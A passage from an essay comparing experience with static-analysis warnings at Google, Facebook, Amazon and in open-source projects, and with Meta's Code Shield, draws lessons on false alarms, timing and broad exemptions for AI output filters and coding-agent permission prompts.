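Someone who clicks "Not useful" can also send a bug report to the analyzer's owners. Many of these reports are about correct warnings that developers have misread. For example, one Error Prone check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function, and about once a week a developer complained that the number of values was right. The warning was always correct because the function recognized only one kind of placeholder and the developer had used another. The complaints stopped after the team explained this in the message. Coverity's staff had lost an argument with a customer over a correct report, but Google's team could rewrite the warning for everyone.

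A few bad rules can cause much of the annoyance. During AutoCommenter's trial with about 3,000 volunteers, the favourable share of clicks stayed at 54%. Fifteen developers reviewed about 370 of its comments and found that some of the useless ones cited a whole page of dense guidance, while others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. The team calculated that dropping 17 guidelines would have raised the favourable share to 66%. It then dropped five more and rewrote the summaries of the most common ones, which raised the share to 80%.

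Early in the development of Tricorder, Google let developers hide the results of any style checker they disliked. When the Tricorder team removed these settings, developers complained immediately, and many of the complaints were justified. The C++ checker had been running on files in another language, Objective-C, and the HTML checker was almost never useful. The team fixed the first and disabled the second. Until then, developers had hidden the bad warnings, so the people who could have fixed the checkers didn't hear about the problem.

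### The same kind of fault before and after check-in

Google's build system logs every build, so the Error Prone team could find developers who had recently run into a particular compiler error. The team surveyed them, along with developers who had received a fix for the same problem in code already checked in to the shared codebase. Developers judged 74% of the issues caught by the compiler to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in checked-in code. They called 6% of the compiler-caught issues critical, but none of those in checked-in code.

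People may take a warning more seriously when it comes early, but the survey can't show how much timing alone changes their opinion, because the two groups were judging different faults. By the time code is checked in, testing and review have usually caught the faults that cause visible trouble, and those that remain are mostly harmless. The Google engineers call this the survivor effect. The survey does show that an early check catches more important faults and saves the work of finding them by other means. The survivor effect also helps explain the dashboard and the Fixit, since both presented developers with faults that had already survived testing and review.

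### Why the method worked at Google

Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository and builds it with one system. The Java compiler is in the repository too, so a tool team can add a check for every Java developer at once. Any engineer can propose a change to any code, and its owners usually approve improvements to old code. Most code has automated tests, which help catch bad fixes before they do damage. Few other organizations have all of this, and even at Google, Chrome and Android use separate systems.

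The tool teams also took responsibility for fixing the faults they found. Management generally didn't require engineers to use analyzers, so the teams had to justify their work by the number of faults fixed. An AI provider has similar control over its own model, and training the model to behave differently is the closest equivalent to fixing those faults. But the provider can't clean up users' requests in advance.

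### How precise a block has to be

Google's limits suggest that AI filters will need to be more precise the more they interrupt people, and that people will tolerate a block only if it is almost never wrong. Google's developers seem to agree. Some teams asked for Tricorder to block changes from entering the shared code when a check failed, usually for their own specialized checks that had no false positives.

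Google's engineers set the limits by judgment and describe no experiment that tried different ones, so their evidence is not a test of the limits. Compiler errors at Google are also easy to understand and fix, so precision may not be the only reason developers accept them. Google's engineers, like Facebook's, allow that security checks for critical problems may be an exception.

Most AI filters that block text fall far short of Google's standard. In the earlier example of a filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of harmless exchanges, about 84% of the alarms were false. Google would not show warnings that are wrong this often, even as comments in code review. The filter behind ChatGPT's "David Mayer" error also gave people less help than a compiler error, which explains the fault and often supplies the fix.

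A provider could test the prediction by using the same classifier to block flagged replies or actions for some users and only attach a warning for others. If the prediction is right, a false alarm rate that the warned users tolerate will lead people whose outputs are blocked to reword their requests, switch off the filter where they can, or leave.

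## Facebook: the same warnings shown at two different moments

Google's survey left the effect of timing unclear. Facebook's engineers had a better comparison because they ran the same analyzer in two ways and believed the false positive rate was the same in both.

### From a nightly run to code review

Infer came to Facebook in 2013 with engineers from Monoidics, the startup that had built it. They first used it on Facebook's mobile apps to look for faults that often caused crashes. Such faults are harder to fix on phones than on a website, because a fix reaches only the people who install the update.

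*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes the first deployment of Infer. Every night, Infer analyzed all the code of the Android app and produced a list of issues. The team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team thought fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target, but the developers acted on almost none of the issues they were assigned.

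The team then moved Infer into code review. When a developer submitted a change, Infer analyzed it and commented on the lines with possible faults. It normally reported only faults that the change had introduced. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve, rose to more than 70%. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's developers, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 in the slides for his talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

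Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team, and they gave two reasons. The first was the effort of switching context. A developer who is working on one problem and receives a report about another has to put the first aside, recall how the other code works, and later return to the original problem. During code review, developers already have the change in mind and expect to discuss it.

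The second reason was relevance. It can be hard to find the right person to handle a fault in old code, because its author may have left the company and someone else who knows the code may now be working on something else. A comment on a new change goes to the author of that change, who is probably the right person.

Review comments have to arrive quickly. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues) gives a target of ten minutes on average, but a full analysis could take more than four hours. Infer therefore stored the results of a nightly analysis. For each change, it analyzed only the modified functions and those that depended on them.

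### What else changed

The team did not assign reports at random to the nightly list or to code review, so other differences between the two periods may have affected the result. The first sample was also small, though chance is an unlikely explanation. If each of 20 reports had a 70% chance of being fixed, the probability of developers fixing two or fewer would be less than one in a million. But the team picked the 20 to 30 issues in that sample by hand, and they may not have been typical.

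The biggest difference was the age of the code. The nightly list covered code already in the app, where the survivor effect that Google's engineers described may have left mostly harmless faults. The code review comments covered code that a programmer had just written and was still editing, and a colleague could see whether the programmer dealt with them. The jump in the fix rate reflects all these differences, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from timing.

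A small experiment came closer to isolating the effect of timing. Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues (2017), in *Just-in-Time Static Analysis*, asked 18 academics and professional developers to remove duplicated code from an Android recipe app while keeping leaks of private data to a minimum. Each participant spent ten minutes with each of two analyzers, in random order. Both analyzers used the same rules to detect leaks. One updated its warnings whenever the program was rebuilt and listed those closest to the code the participant was working on first. The other ran at the press of a button, blocked editing until it finished, and then showed all its results at once.

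Participants fixed a leak about twice as fast with the first analyzer. The median time was 33.5 seconds with the first analyzer and 63 with the second in task one, and 24.5 and 54.5 seconds in task two. Participants also tended to fix more leaks with the first analyzer, but that difference was not statistically significant. One participant fixed every leak they found with the first analyzer but skipped most of the early warnings from the second because the explanations looked too long. The experiment supports the developers' account of context switching, although it changed the order of the warnings as well as their timing. It also doesn't show whether people would ignore a list that arrived the next day, because participants were asked to deal with leaks and got the results within minutes.

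### Sending uncertain warnings to specialists

Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyzer for its web code, looks for paths that could carry data from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation. In one example, an attacker could choose a username that turned a form for adding someone to a group into one that deleted an account. Such a path may run through many functions, and the person who wrote one of them may not know about the rest.

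A product developer may also lack the knowledge to judge a security warning. Facebook therefore sends Zoncolan's alarms to different people depending on how reliable that category of alarm has proved. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives the distribution of more than 1,100 serious issues that the tool helped find in 2018:

| Who received the alarm | What happened next | Share of serious issues |
|---|---|---|
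| The author of the change | Zoncolan explained the fault and how an attacker could use it | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | The engineer checked the alarm and could block the change | 33% |
| Other security engineers | They searched the full list, usually for faults in existing code, and passed real ones to the product team | 21% |

New categories start on the full list, where security engineers can filter the alarms by project or by the length of the path. If an alarm is false, the engineer tells Zoncolan's developers why, and they refine the tool. By 2019, about a third of the categories had become reliable enough to run on every proposed change.

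The company reports an "action rate" of about 80% for Zoncolan, but an action can be a security engineer asking a product team for a fix. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Infer's 70%.

Facebook's *Pysa*, about a similar analyzer for the programming language Python, reports that the tool found 330 issues in proposed changes in the first half of 2020. Of these, 150 (45%) were false, 131 were real but less severe because of the circumstances, and 49 were significant. Facebook tolerated a false share well above the 30% at which Coverity saw trouble, but Pysa's main users were security engineers. Facebook's *Mariana Trench* (2021), about its analyzer for Android apps, says the company wants to find paths an attacker could exploit even if they rarely occur in normal use. Google's developers gave a fault's rarity as a reason to ignore a warning, but attackers look for rare cases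 on purpose.

Ordinary engineers can also put up with many false alarms if each one takes little time to dismiss. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Facebook's parent company that uses AI to help write tests for risky code changes. When a test suggested that a change had broken something, the team sent the engineer a short chat message asking whether the new behavior was intended. Only eight of 41 alarms (19.5%) were right, but four of those eight pointed to changes that would have caused serious failures. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. But the messages went to only 41 engineers over about six weeks, so the trial doesn't show how people would respond to such alarms every day.

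Showing useful information to the wrong people can slow work down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials at Meta of an AI tool that suggests code in response to a reviewer's comment. When reviewers could also see the suggestions, reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers stopped to check them. The team then collapsed the suggestions for reviewers while showing them to the code's authors, and the slowdown disappeared. The trials tested suggested fixes rather than warnings and measured time, so they support only the narrower point that showing information to more people can add work.

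### Why Facebook counts actions

Facebook's engineers track which reports people act on and which faults an analyzer should have caught but missed. They learn of missed faults through crash records, security reviews and outside researchers who report vulnerabilities for a reward. By 2019 they knew of about 11 that Zoncolan had missed, though there may be others that nobody has discovered.

False positives are hard to count for a different reason. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes an analyzer within Infer that finds data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. Sometimes neither the programmer nor the reviewer could tell whether a report was right, even after hours of work.

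Developers' actions are easier to record, but they are an imperfect guide to whether reports are right. RacerD's fix rate was 50% over six months. Some developers fixed the fault in a later change, which the measure didn't count. Others couldn't fix it because the cause was in another team's code. Some of the resolved reports needed only a note in the code about how it was meant to run.

To estimate the effect of these other reasons, Blackshear and colleagues looked at a check for values that a program stores and never uses. In theory this check produces no false positives, yet its fix rate was only 70%. They reasoned that other reasons account for at least 30 percentage points of any shortfall, and so estimated that about 20% of RacerD's reports were false positives. This is a rough guess. If Infer's earlier reports had a fix rate of 70% and nearly 20% of them were false, other reasons accounted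 for only about 10 points, so the number of points to subtract must vary from one check to another.

### When a good rule's fix rate falls

A study at Amazon found another problem with fix rates. They can fall because a rule has worked. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues followed developers for up to 12 months after their first warning from one of five rules. They recorded whether the developers fixed the fault and whether their later code followed the rule without a new warning.

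One rule concerned programs that open files and fail to close them. Of 246 developers who received a first warning, 142 (58%) fixed the fault during the same review. Only 62 of the 246 later submitted another change to which the rule applied:

- 48 wrote correct code and received no warning.
- 4 received a warning and fixed the fault.
- 10 received a warning and left the fault in place.

The fix rate in this second round was 4 out of 14 (29%), half the earlier rate. But 52 of the 62 developers (84%) ended up with code that followed the rule. The fix rate fell because most of the people who accepted the rule no longer triggered it, while those who disagreed with it still did.

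After a few warnings, the fix rates of all five rules settled at around 20%, which hid large differences in developers' behavior. Luo and colleagues looked at developers with at least three relevant changes. For the rule about open files, 19% of them left the fault in at least half of their later changes, compared with 81% for a rule about naming the expected owner of a storage location.

Luo and colleagues had no comparison group without warnings, so some of the 48 may have already known the rule and broken it once by mistake. Few developers returned to the same kind of code, and the study did not aim for statistically significant results. It also covered only rules about the correct use of particular functions, which may be easier to learn than how to avoid an unexpected missing value.

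Fix rates are also higher for faults that are easy to fix. A developer can usually remove a password from the code at once, but replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to other systems that use it. A warning about encryption may therefore have a low fix rate and still influence the developer's next project.

### When an AI filter should raise an alarm, and to whom

Facebook's experience suggests that people may respond very differently to two AI filters with the same precision. Timing, relevance to the person's current work, and who sees the warning probably matter as much as precision. A user supervising a coding agent is likely to pay more attention to a flag on a command the agent is about to run than to the same flag in a list the next morning.

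A chatbot's block already appears at the right moment and concerns the user's current request, so better timing can't help much. The provider could still change who handles doubtful cases. Facebook's security engineers tolerated a high rate of false alarms, and trained reviewers might likewise tolerate a rate that would drive users away. But they would need time to decide and would have to read private conversations.

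A company could test the prediction on its own coding agents by randomly showing some flags to the user immediately, some to the user at the end of the session, and some to a security engineer. It should count how many harmful actions each group prevents or reverses, and how many harmless ones it stops by mistake. Measuring only the share of flags that people act on would not be enough, because that share can fall when users learn to give clearer instructions and rise when the most frustrated users leave. If the prediction is right, users will catch more harmful actions when they see flags immediately, even though the same share of flags is false in every group.

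## Open-source projects: how developers silence warnings

Google's tool team could take away the settings that let developers hide warnings. Open-source projects rarely have such a team. Their developers pick an analyzer and silence unwanted warnings themselves, often with a comment in the code. Because these comments and their change history are public, researchers can count suppressions, see how long they last and check what they hide.

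### What a suppression covers

Pylint, an analyzer for Python, has a check called `no-member`. It warns when code uses a part of an object that doesn't seem to exist. Suppose a program adds an `owner` to each task while it is running. Pylint doesn't run the program, so it raises a false alarm, and a developer silences it at the top of the function:

```python
def print_summary():
    # pylint: disable=no-member
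    task = Task()
    print(task.owner)   # correct, but Pylint would warn about it
    print(task.onwer)   # a misspelling that somebody adds a year later
```

Because the comment has a line to itself, it applies to the rest of the function. It hides both the false alarm and the correct warning about the misspelling, which will crash the program. If the developer had put the comment at the end of the line with `task.owner`, Pylint would still report the misspelling.

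Pylint's *Messages control* explains how to suppress warnings for one line, a block such as one branch of an `if` statement, or a whole function. A comment at the top of a file covers the file, and a configuration setting can cover the entire project. Developers can silence anything from a single check to every check Pylint has. Unlike a suppression on a line the developer has just looked at, a file-level or project-wide one also applies to code written later.

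### More suppressions every year

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 281 popular Python projects and found 46 that used Pylint. The developers of these projects had written 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code, or about one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, while Salt had 3,200. These counts leave out the configuration files that 26 of the 46 projects use to filter warnings, so a project without suppression comments may still silence a lot of warnings.

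More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions, such as naming. About 10% concerned likely bugs, and only 0.5% concerned security. These shares don't show which warnings developers were most willing to silence, because the study doesn't include how many of each kind Pylint raised.

Hu and colleagues followed ten of the projects through their history and found that the number of suppressions generally rose. It sometimes jumped when developers worked through a backlog, fixing some warnings and silencing the rest. In one such effort, the developers of a project called DVC added 55 suppressions in a single change. Some sudden drops had little to do with the warnings. The number in one project fell from 530 to 230 because its developers deleted 199 files, and in another it fell from 290 to 105 after the developers switched analyzers. The counts are not adjusted for code size, so part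 of the growth may reflect larger projects.

The researchers also traced 2,146 individual suppressions. When developers removed one, they usually did so within months. Those that lasted longer tended to stay. In August 2023, the code formatter yapf still had suppressions from April 2015. More than 800 suppressions had recorded lifetimes under 309 days, but some of these may have been recent additions that were still in place when the study period ended.

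*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in a particular situation. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Allowing for exclusions that had not been withdrawn by the end of the study, the paper estimates that 90% were still in force after one year and 87% after three. Exclusions also grew faster than the collection itself, with the net number per rule rising from less than 0.1 to about 0.57.

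Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last so long because they stop the alarms that usually prompt people to review a rule. Whoever is dealing with the noise can also add an exclusion in a minute, but removing one means finding out why it was added and whether anything now depends on it, and nobody is responsible for doing that. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a type of attack as on rules with a backup, although the comparison included only 71 exclusions on rules without a backup.

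These figures come from a program that looked for exclusions by comparing successive versions of each rule. One author manually checked a sample of the additions the program found and confirmed about 83% of them.

### How a suppression outlives its reason

In the newest versions of the ten Python projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. Hu and colleagues call these suppressions "useless". Their example covers the first two steps below, and the third is a hypothetical continuation.

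```python
# 1. Hides a warning, because class names should look like CodeReader
class code_reader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name

# 2. Hides nothing, because a developer has corrected the name
class CodeReader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name

# 3. Hides a new warning, because another developer has changed the name
class code_reader_v2:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
```

The developer who corrected the name had no need to touch the comment. With or without it, Pylint would have reported nothing.

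A suppression can also become useless when the analyzer improves. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a paper on an AI agent that deals with analyzer warnings, gives the example of a SonarQube warning that a variable was unused. Following the official advice to delete the variable would have broken the program. SonarQube's developers corrected the mistake in a later version. Any developer who had suppressed the warning before then was right to do so, but no longer needed the suppression.

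Most useless suppressions only clutter the code, but Hu and colleagues found six that had started to hide new warnings. One of these covered a single line and had no effect until a developer changed code 29 lines above it.

Suppressions that were still in use also hid warnings that nobody had decided to hide. Across 1,537 histories, the researchers found 59 cases, including those six, in which a suppression hid more warnings after a change than before it. Together these suppressions may have unintentionally hidden at least 184 later warnings. Scope made a large difference:

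| Scope of the suppression | Number in the newest versions | Of these, hiding nothing | Cases that may have hidden later warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |

File-level suppressions made up less than 6% of the total but accounted for 34 of the 59 cases. Line-level suppressions made up 55% of the total and accounted for only four cases. The last column comes from the projects' histories and the others come from their newest versions, so dividing the last column by another would not give an exact risk, but the difference is too large for this mismatch to explain.

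In the most extreme case, a developer added a comment that silenced a check for a whole file in order to hide three warnings. The comment later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program and at least 264 lines away. Someone editing that part of the file would not have seen the comment on the screen. They may not have known about it, since in 36 of the 59 cases different people added the comment and made the later edit. On average, the two changes were 231 days apart.

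The 59 cases are only about 4% of the histories. The true number is probably higher, because Hu and colleagues compared the number of hidden warnings before and after each change and would have missed a new warning that replaced an old one. They also didn't check how many of the 184 warnings pointed to real faults. The 56 in the extreme case were about test code that used internal parts of the program, which programmers often do on purpose. The study shows that broad suppressions hide later warnings, but it doesn't show how much damage this does.

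### Cleaning up old suppressions

Developers seldom look for suppressions they could remove. Of 23 changes that removed suppressions, nine did so as a side effect of other work, eight because the suppression had become useless, and five because the developer had fixed the underlying problem. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but only if developers turn the option on. Hu and colleagues knew of no other analyzer with this feature, although JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* documents a similar check in its code editors.

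ESLint, an analyzer for JavaScript, now offers a broad suppression that is less likely to hide new faults. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a command that silences every existing error in a project and records the number of errors for each rule in each file. If a file had two errors of one kind and now has five, ESLint shows all five, because the count doesn't identify the new ones. ESLint also reports when the recorded counts include errors that no longer occur. A new error can still stay hidden if a developer fixes an old one of the same kind in the same file, because the count doesn't change.

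### Why developers silence warnings

For the Python projects, Hu and colleagues worked out the reasons from code changes, commit messages and replies from 11 developers. They also used reports from 46 student projects, in which teams of four each built an Android app, ran several analyzers on it and explained why they left certain warnings unfixed.

| Reason for silencing the warning | Python projects | Student projects |
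|---|---|---|
| False positive | 31% | 38% |
| Problem in code from a third party | 4% | 8% |
| Unsuitable analyzer settings | 0% | 38% |
| Misleading message | 6% | 8% |
| The developers' own conventions | 35% | Under 1% |
| Too much effort for too little benefit | 13% | 3% |
| Unfinished code | Under 1% | 6% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

The two groups worked under different conditions. The students were told to fix every warning that wasn't truly useless and to justify the rest in graded coursework, so they had good reason not to write that a fix was too much trouble. A few causes also account for much of the students' column. For example, 51 of their 95 false positives occurred because one analyzer couldn't read two common JavaScript keywords.

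*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), a larger study of Java code, seems at first to contradict these results. It covered 1,425 projects that used FindBugs, the analyzer Google had tried, or its successor SpotBugs. In 168 projects, developers had silenced warnings through configuration files, and in 91 they had used annotations, markers in the code much like Pylint's comments. The researchers classified only 5% of the sampled configuration-file suppressions and 4% of the sampled annotations as responses to false positives.

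Much of the gap comes from how false positives are defined. Liargkovas and colleagues used a separate category, "wrong tool assumption", for warnings where the analyzer correctly recognized a pattern but the pattern was not a problem in that program, or the suggested fix would have made the code needlessly complicated. This category made up 40% of the sample from configuration files and 34% of the annotations. Many developers would call such a warning a false positive, and Google would count it as an effective false positive. Adding these warnings to the study's false positives brings the shares to 45% and 38%, not far from those in the Python and student projects.

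Another 27% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of the annotations hid correct warnings that developers had left for later. Most of the warnings hidden by these annotations would have been easy to fix. The remaining suppressions mostly concerned tests, generated files and other code to which the analyzer's standards didn't really apply.

### Justified or merely convenient

Some suppressions are clearly justified because the warning is a false positive or concerns someone else's code, which the developer often can't change. These two reasons account for 35% of the silenced warnings in the Python projects and 45% in the student projects. Developers clearly silenced 13% and 9%, respectively, for convenience, because the code was unfinished or they thought a fix wasn't worth the effort.

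That leaves about half of the warnings in each group. In many of these cases, the warning was correct but the developer had a good reason to silence it. One developer had given a function a name that broke Pylint's rules because the name matched one in a library the program used. In other cases, people chose a poor method. Students, for example, silenced warnings one at a time when a better setting would have prevented them.

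Even the apparently clear cases depend on someone's judgment of why a developer acted. Liargkovas and colleagues had two people label each suppression separately, and the two agreed on 84% of those in configuration files and 91% of the annotations. This shows they applied the categories consistently, but they could not know from the code what the developers had been thinking. The developers may also have misjudged the warnings. The programmer who argued with Coverity's staff over the end of an array would have sincerely called suppressing that warning a response to a false positive.

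Many developers don't examine a warning closely enough to know whether silencing it is justified. *Designing UIs for Static Analysis Tools*, by Tiganov, Nguyen Quang Do and Ali, summarizes an earlier study of 87 developers and 17 analyzers at Software AG. To save time, 44% of the participants marked warnings as false positives based only on their type. Some also ignored or suppressed warnings whose descriptions they didn't understand, which is how Coverity's cycle of lost trust begins.

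Developers sometimes have good reason to judge a warning by its type. The engineers at Software AG had learned which functions the analyzer handled badly, and they dismissed warnings that involved them. The 44% is a share of people, not warnings, so it doesn't measure how many real faults they dismissed. But a developer who decides that a type of warning is always wrong has in effect suppressed it across the whole project, without leaving a trace in the code that a colleague could question.

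A written reason would make suppressions easier to review. Microsoft (2025) announced better tracking and justification of suppressions in its C++ analyzer. A justification helps only if it gives the real reason, and a developer in a hurry can type "false positive" without checking.

### Broad exemptions from AI filters

Developers often choose narrow suppressions. Most of the Python comments covered a line or a block. In the Java projects, nearly half of the annotations covered a single method, and only about 11% of the suppressions in configuration files applied to a whole project, fewer than Liargkovas and colleagues had expected. But these counts understate the effect of broad suppressions, because one project-wide rule can hide as many warnings as hundreds of comments. Neither study measured how many warnings the project-wide rules hid.

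AI products give people a stronger reason to choose a broad exemption than static analysis tools do. A comment that silences a warning on one line works for as long as the line exists. Permission for a single action by a coding agent normally expires after the agent acts, so the next similar action brings another request. A user who is tired of these requests can end them with a rule that always allows a certain kind of command.

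The record of suppressions therefore suggests that users of AI filters will prefer one broad, lasting exemption to many narrow decisions, and that the exemption will later hide correct alarms. For example, a user might allow an agent to delete files without asking during a throwaway experiment. If that rule still applies months later, when the agent is working on a folder with the only copy of someone's data, the user will get no alarm to remind them of the rule.

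The prediction would be wrong if most users kept approving actions one at a time after dozens of requests, or if they regularly deleted rules they no longer needed. A provider could check both in its records. To find out what the exemptions hide, it would also have to keep running the filter on exempted actions without showing users the results, and have reviewers judge a sample of the hidden warnings.

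## Meta's Code Shield: a static analyzer applied to code written by AI

Meta's Code Shield is both a static analyzer and an output filter. It checks code written by AI models before the code reaches a user or a project. Meta released it in 2024 with its Llama 3 language models. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of an open-source set of filters for AI agents, which Meta also uses in production.

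### How Code Shield scans code

Code Shield's rules cover eight programming languages and more than 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of mistakes that can make software insecure. Some rules are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters. Others use Semgrep, an analyzer that matches the structure of code, so spacing and line breaks don't affect the match.

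Meta's *CodeShield*, the tool's documentation, describes a scan in two stages:

1. Code Shield runs simple checks that take less than 100 milliseconds. In Meta's own use, about 90% of inputs go no further.
2. If these checks find something suspicious, Code Shield runs a fuller analysis. This takes about 300 milliseconds on average, and longer for complicated code.

Most users would hardly notice the delay, but such a short scan leaves little time to follow a value through dozens of steps, the way Infer did in OpenSSL.

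The developers of each application decide what happens to flagged code. According to *CodeShield*, the tool's page on the Python package site PyPI, a chatbot can add a warning to its reply or block the reply. According to the same page, Code Shield flags poor practice as well as faults that an attacker could use directly.

In an example from Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial*, a model writes a function that stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Code Shield blocks the reply, although it rates all three messages only as warnings. It also reports three unsafe function calls when there is only one, because three rules matched the same line. A user who looked for the other two might start to doubt the tool, as Coverity's customers did after a foolish report.

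### What 1,000 snippets would yield

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) gives the main accuracy figures for the Insecure Code Detector, the set of 189 rules on which Meta built Code Shield. The researchers labelled 50 pieces of AI-written code by hand for each language and compared their labels with the detector's results. The detector's precision was 96% and its recall was 79%.

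In the same study, the detector flagged about 30% of the code that seven models wrote for its test cases. If 30% of 1,000 snippets are insecure, these figures give:

- 300 insecure snippets, of which the detector catches 237 and misses 63
- 700 secure snippets, of which it flags about 10 by mistake

Ten false alarms among 700 secure snippets is a false positive rate of about 1.4%. This is nearly four times the rate of the chatbot filter in the first section, whose precision was only 2.4%. The difference comes from the base rate, which was 1 in 10,000 there and is 30% here. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would do much worse on rarer faults:

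| Share of insecure snippets | Caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 237 | 10 | 96% |
| 1% | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 14 | 0.6% |

The 1% row may be closer to everyday use. Bhatt and colleagues designed their test prompts to elicit insecure code, by taking open-source code that the detector had flagged and asking models to continue it or write something similar. In production, according to PyPI, more than 98% of traffic passed the first stage as harmless. That roughly matches the 1% row, where the detector would flag about 2% of snippets. But according to Meta's newer documentation, about 10% of inputs go to the second stage, so the true share of insecure code remains uncertain.

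Similar analyzers have done worse in other tests of AI-written code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, built a set of 1,080 samples with verdicts checked by people, and 61% of the samples were secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human verdicts. The totals were close because Semgrep wrongly flagged about as many secure samples as it missed insecure ones.

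Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analyzers Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three models. On tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions, between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were secure, and flagged programs were only slightly more likely to be insecure than working programs in general. On another set of tasks, which often led to faults with no recognizable pattern, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure working programs.

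These studies don't directly contradict Meta's figures, because they used different rules and a different standard. Bhatt and colleagues asked whether code followed an insecure practice, while Lunghi and colleagues asked whether somebody could exploit the program, or whether it failed a security test. Even experts disagree about this. Two engineers who labelled the same 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on only 33. Meta's test cases also came from faults that the detector already knew how to find, which probably raised its recall.

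### One rule and a harmless snippet

MD5 turns data of any size into a short code called a hash. It is a poor way to protect passwords, but it works well enough for finding duplicate photos in a family album:

```python
import hashlib

def is_duplicate(photo_a, photo_b):
    return hashlib.md5(photo_a).digest() == hashlib.md5(photo_b).digest()
```

The public Semgrep rule *insecure-hash-algorithm-md5* would flag this function. The rule matches any call to `hashlib.md5`, whatever the program does with the result. Code Shield's own rule may differ in detail, but the warnings in Meta's tutorial are also about MD5 in general rather than its use for passwords specifically.

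The Semgrep rule skips calls marked `usedforsecurity=False`. A programmer can add this marker in the photo function, but the rule doesn't check whether the marker is true. It would also skip a marked call in a function that stores passwords, and it wouldn't flag a program that stored passwords without hashing them at all. A classifier that reads the surrounding code could in principle tell these cases apart.

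Filters that look for exact copies have a related weakness. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) found that blocking word-for-word copies of a model's training data still let near copies through.

The MD5 rule does not meet Google's standards for a check that can stop a build, because it raises false alarms on ordinary code. It might work well enough as a code review comment, where a developer can see that the function only compares photos and decline the change.

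### When an AI agent reads the warning

That developer may no longer see the warning first. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the LlamaFirewall paper, explains that Code Shield can hold back insecure code until the agent has fixed it. Semgrep sells a similar service that scans every file Claude Code writes, and reports more than three million scans a week.

An agent doesn't tire of warnings the way a person does, and it often starts a new task with no record of earlier false alarms, so Coverity's cycle of lost trust may not apply to it. Experiments so far suggest that an agent may instead act on a false alarm and break working code.

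Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line their models wrote. If it raised a warning, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, 18% of the warnings led to a program that worked and was secure where the original had not been. Another 9% led to a broken program where the original had worked, and in 8% the warning disappeared but the program was still insecure. In most other cases, the warning remained or the original program had been secure anyway. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 1% of the warnings led to a fix and 23% led to a working program being broken.

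One false alarm did particular damage in tasks that required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, the closed environment in which it ran. Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this, because it can expose a server to strangers. Although the prompt gave the task priority over the analyzer's advice, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, whereas a developer who ignored the false alarm would have left the working code alone. Attacks on DeepSeek's servers succeeded less often afterwards, mainly because fewer of the servers worked.

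The models did not always remove flagged behavior. One rule prohibited opening web addresses supplied by the user, but many tasks required it, and DeepSeek kept the behavior in about half of the cases flagged under that rule.

A clean scan was also a poor measure of success. On the tasks where analyzers raised the most warnings, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 10% to 57%. But according to a separate AI judge, the share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. DeepSeek reached almost the same level, 63.5%, by criticizing and revising its own code without an analyzer, though it wrote about ten times as much text.

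*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, cites evidence that analyzers can overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21 when used alone. It also mentions a study by Dolcetti and colleagues in which the best model fixed 39 of 44 reported faults. That study also used analyzers to check the fixes, so in some of the 39 cases the warning may have disappeared while the fault remained.

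### Fixing the fault or deleting the feature

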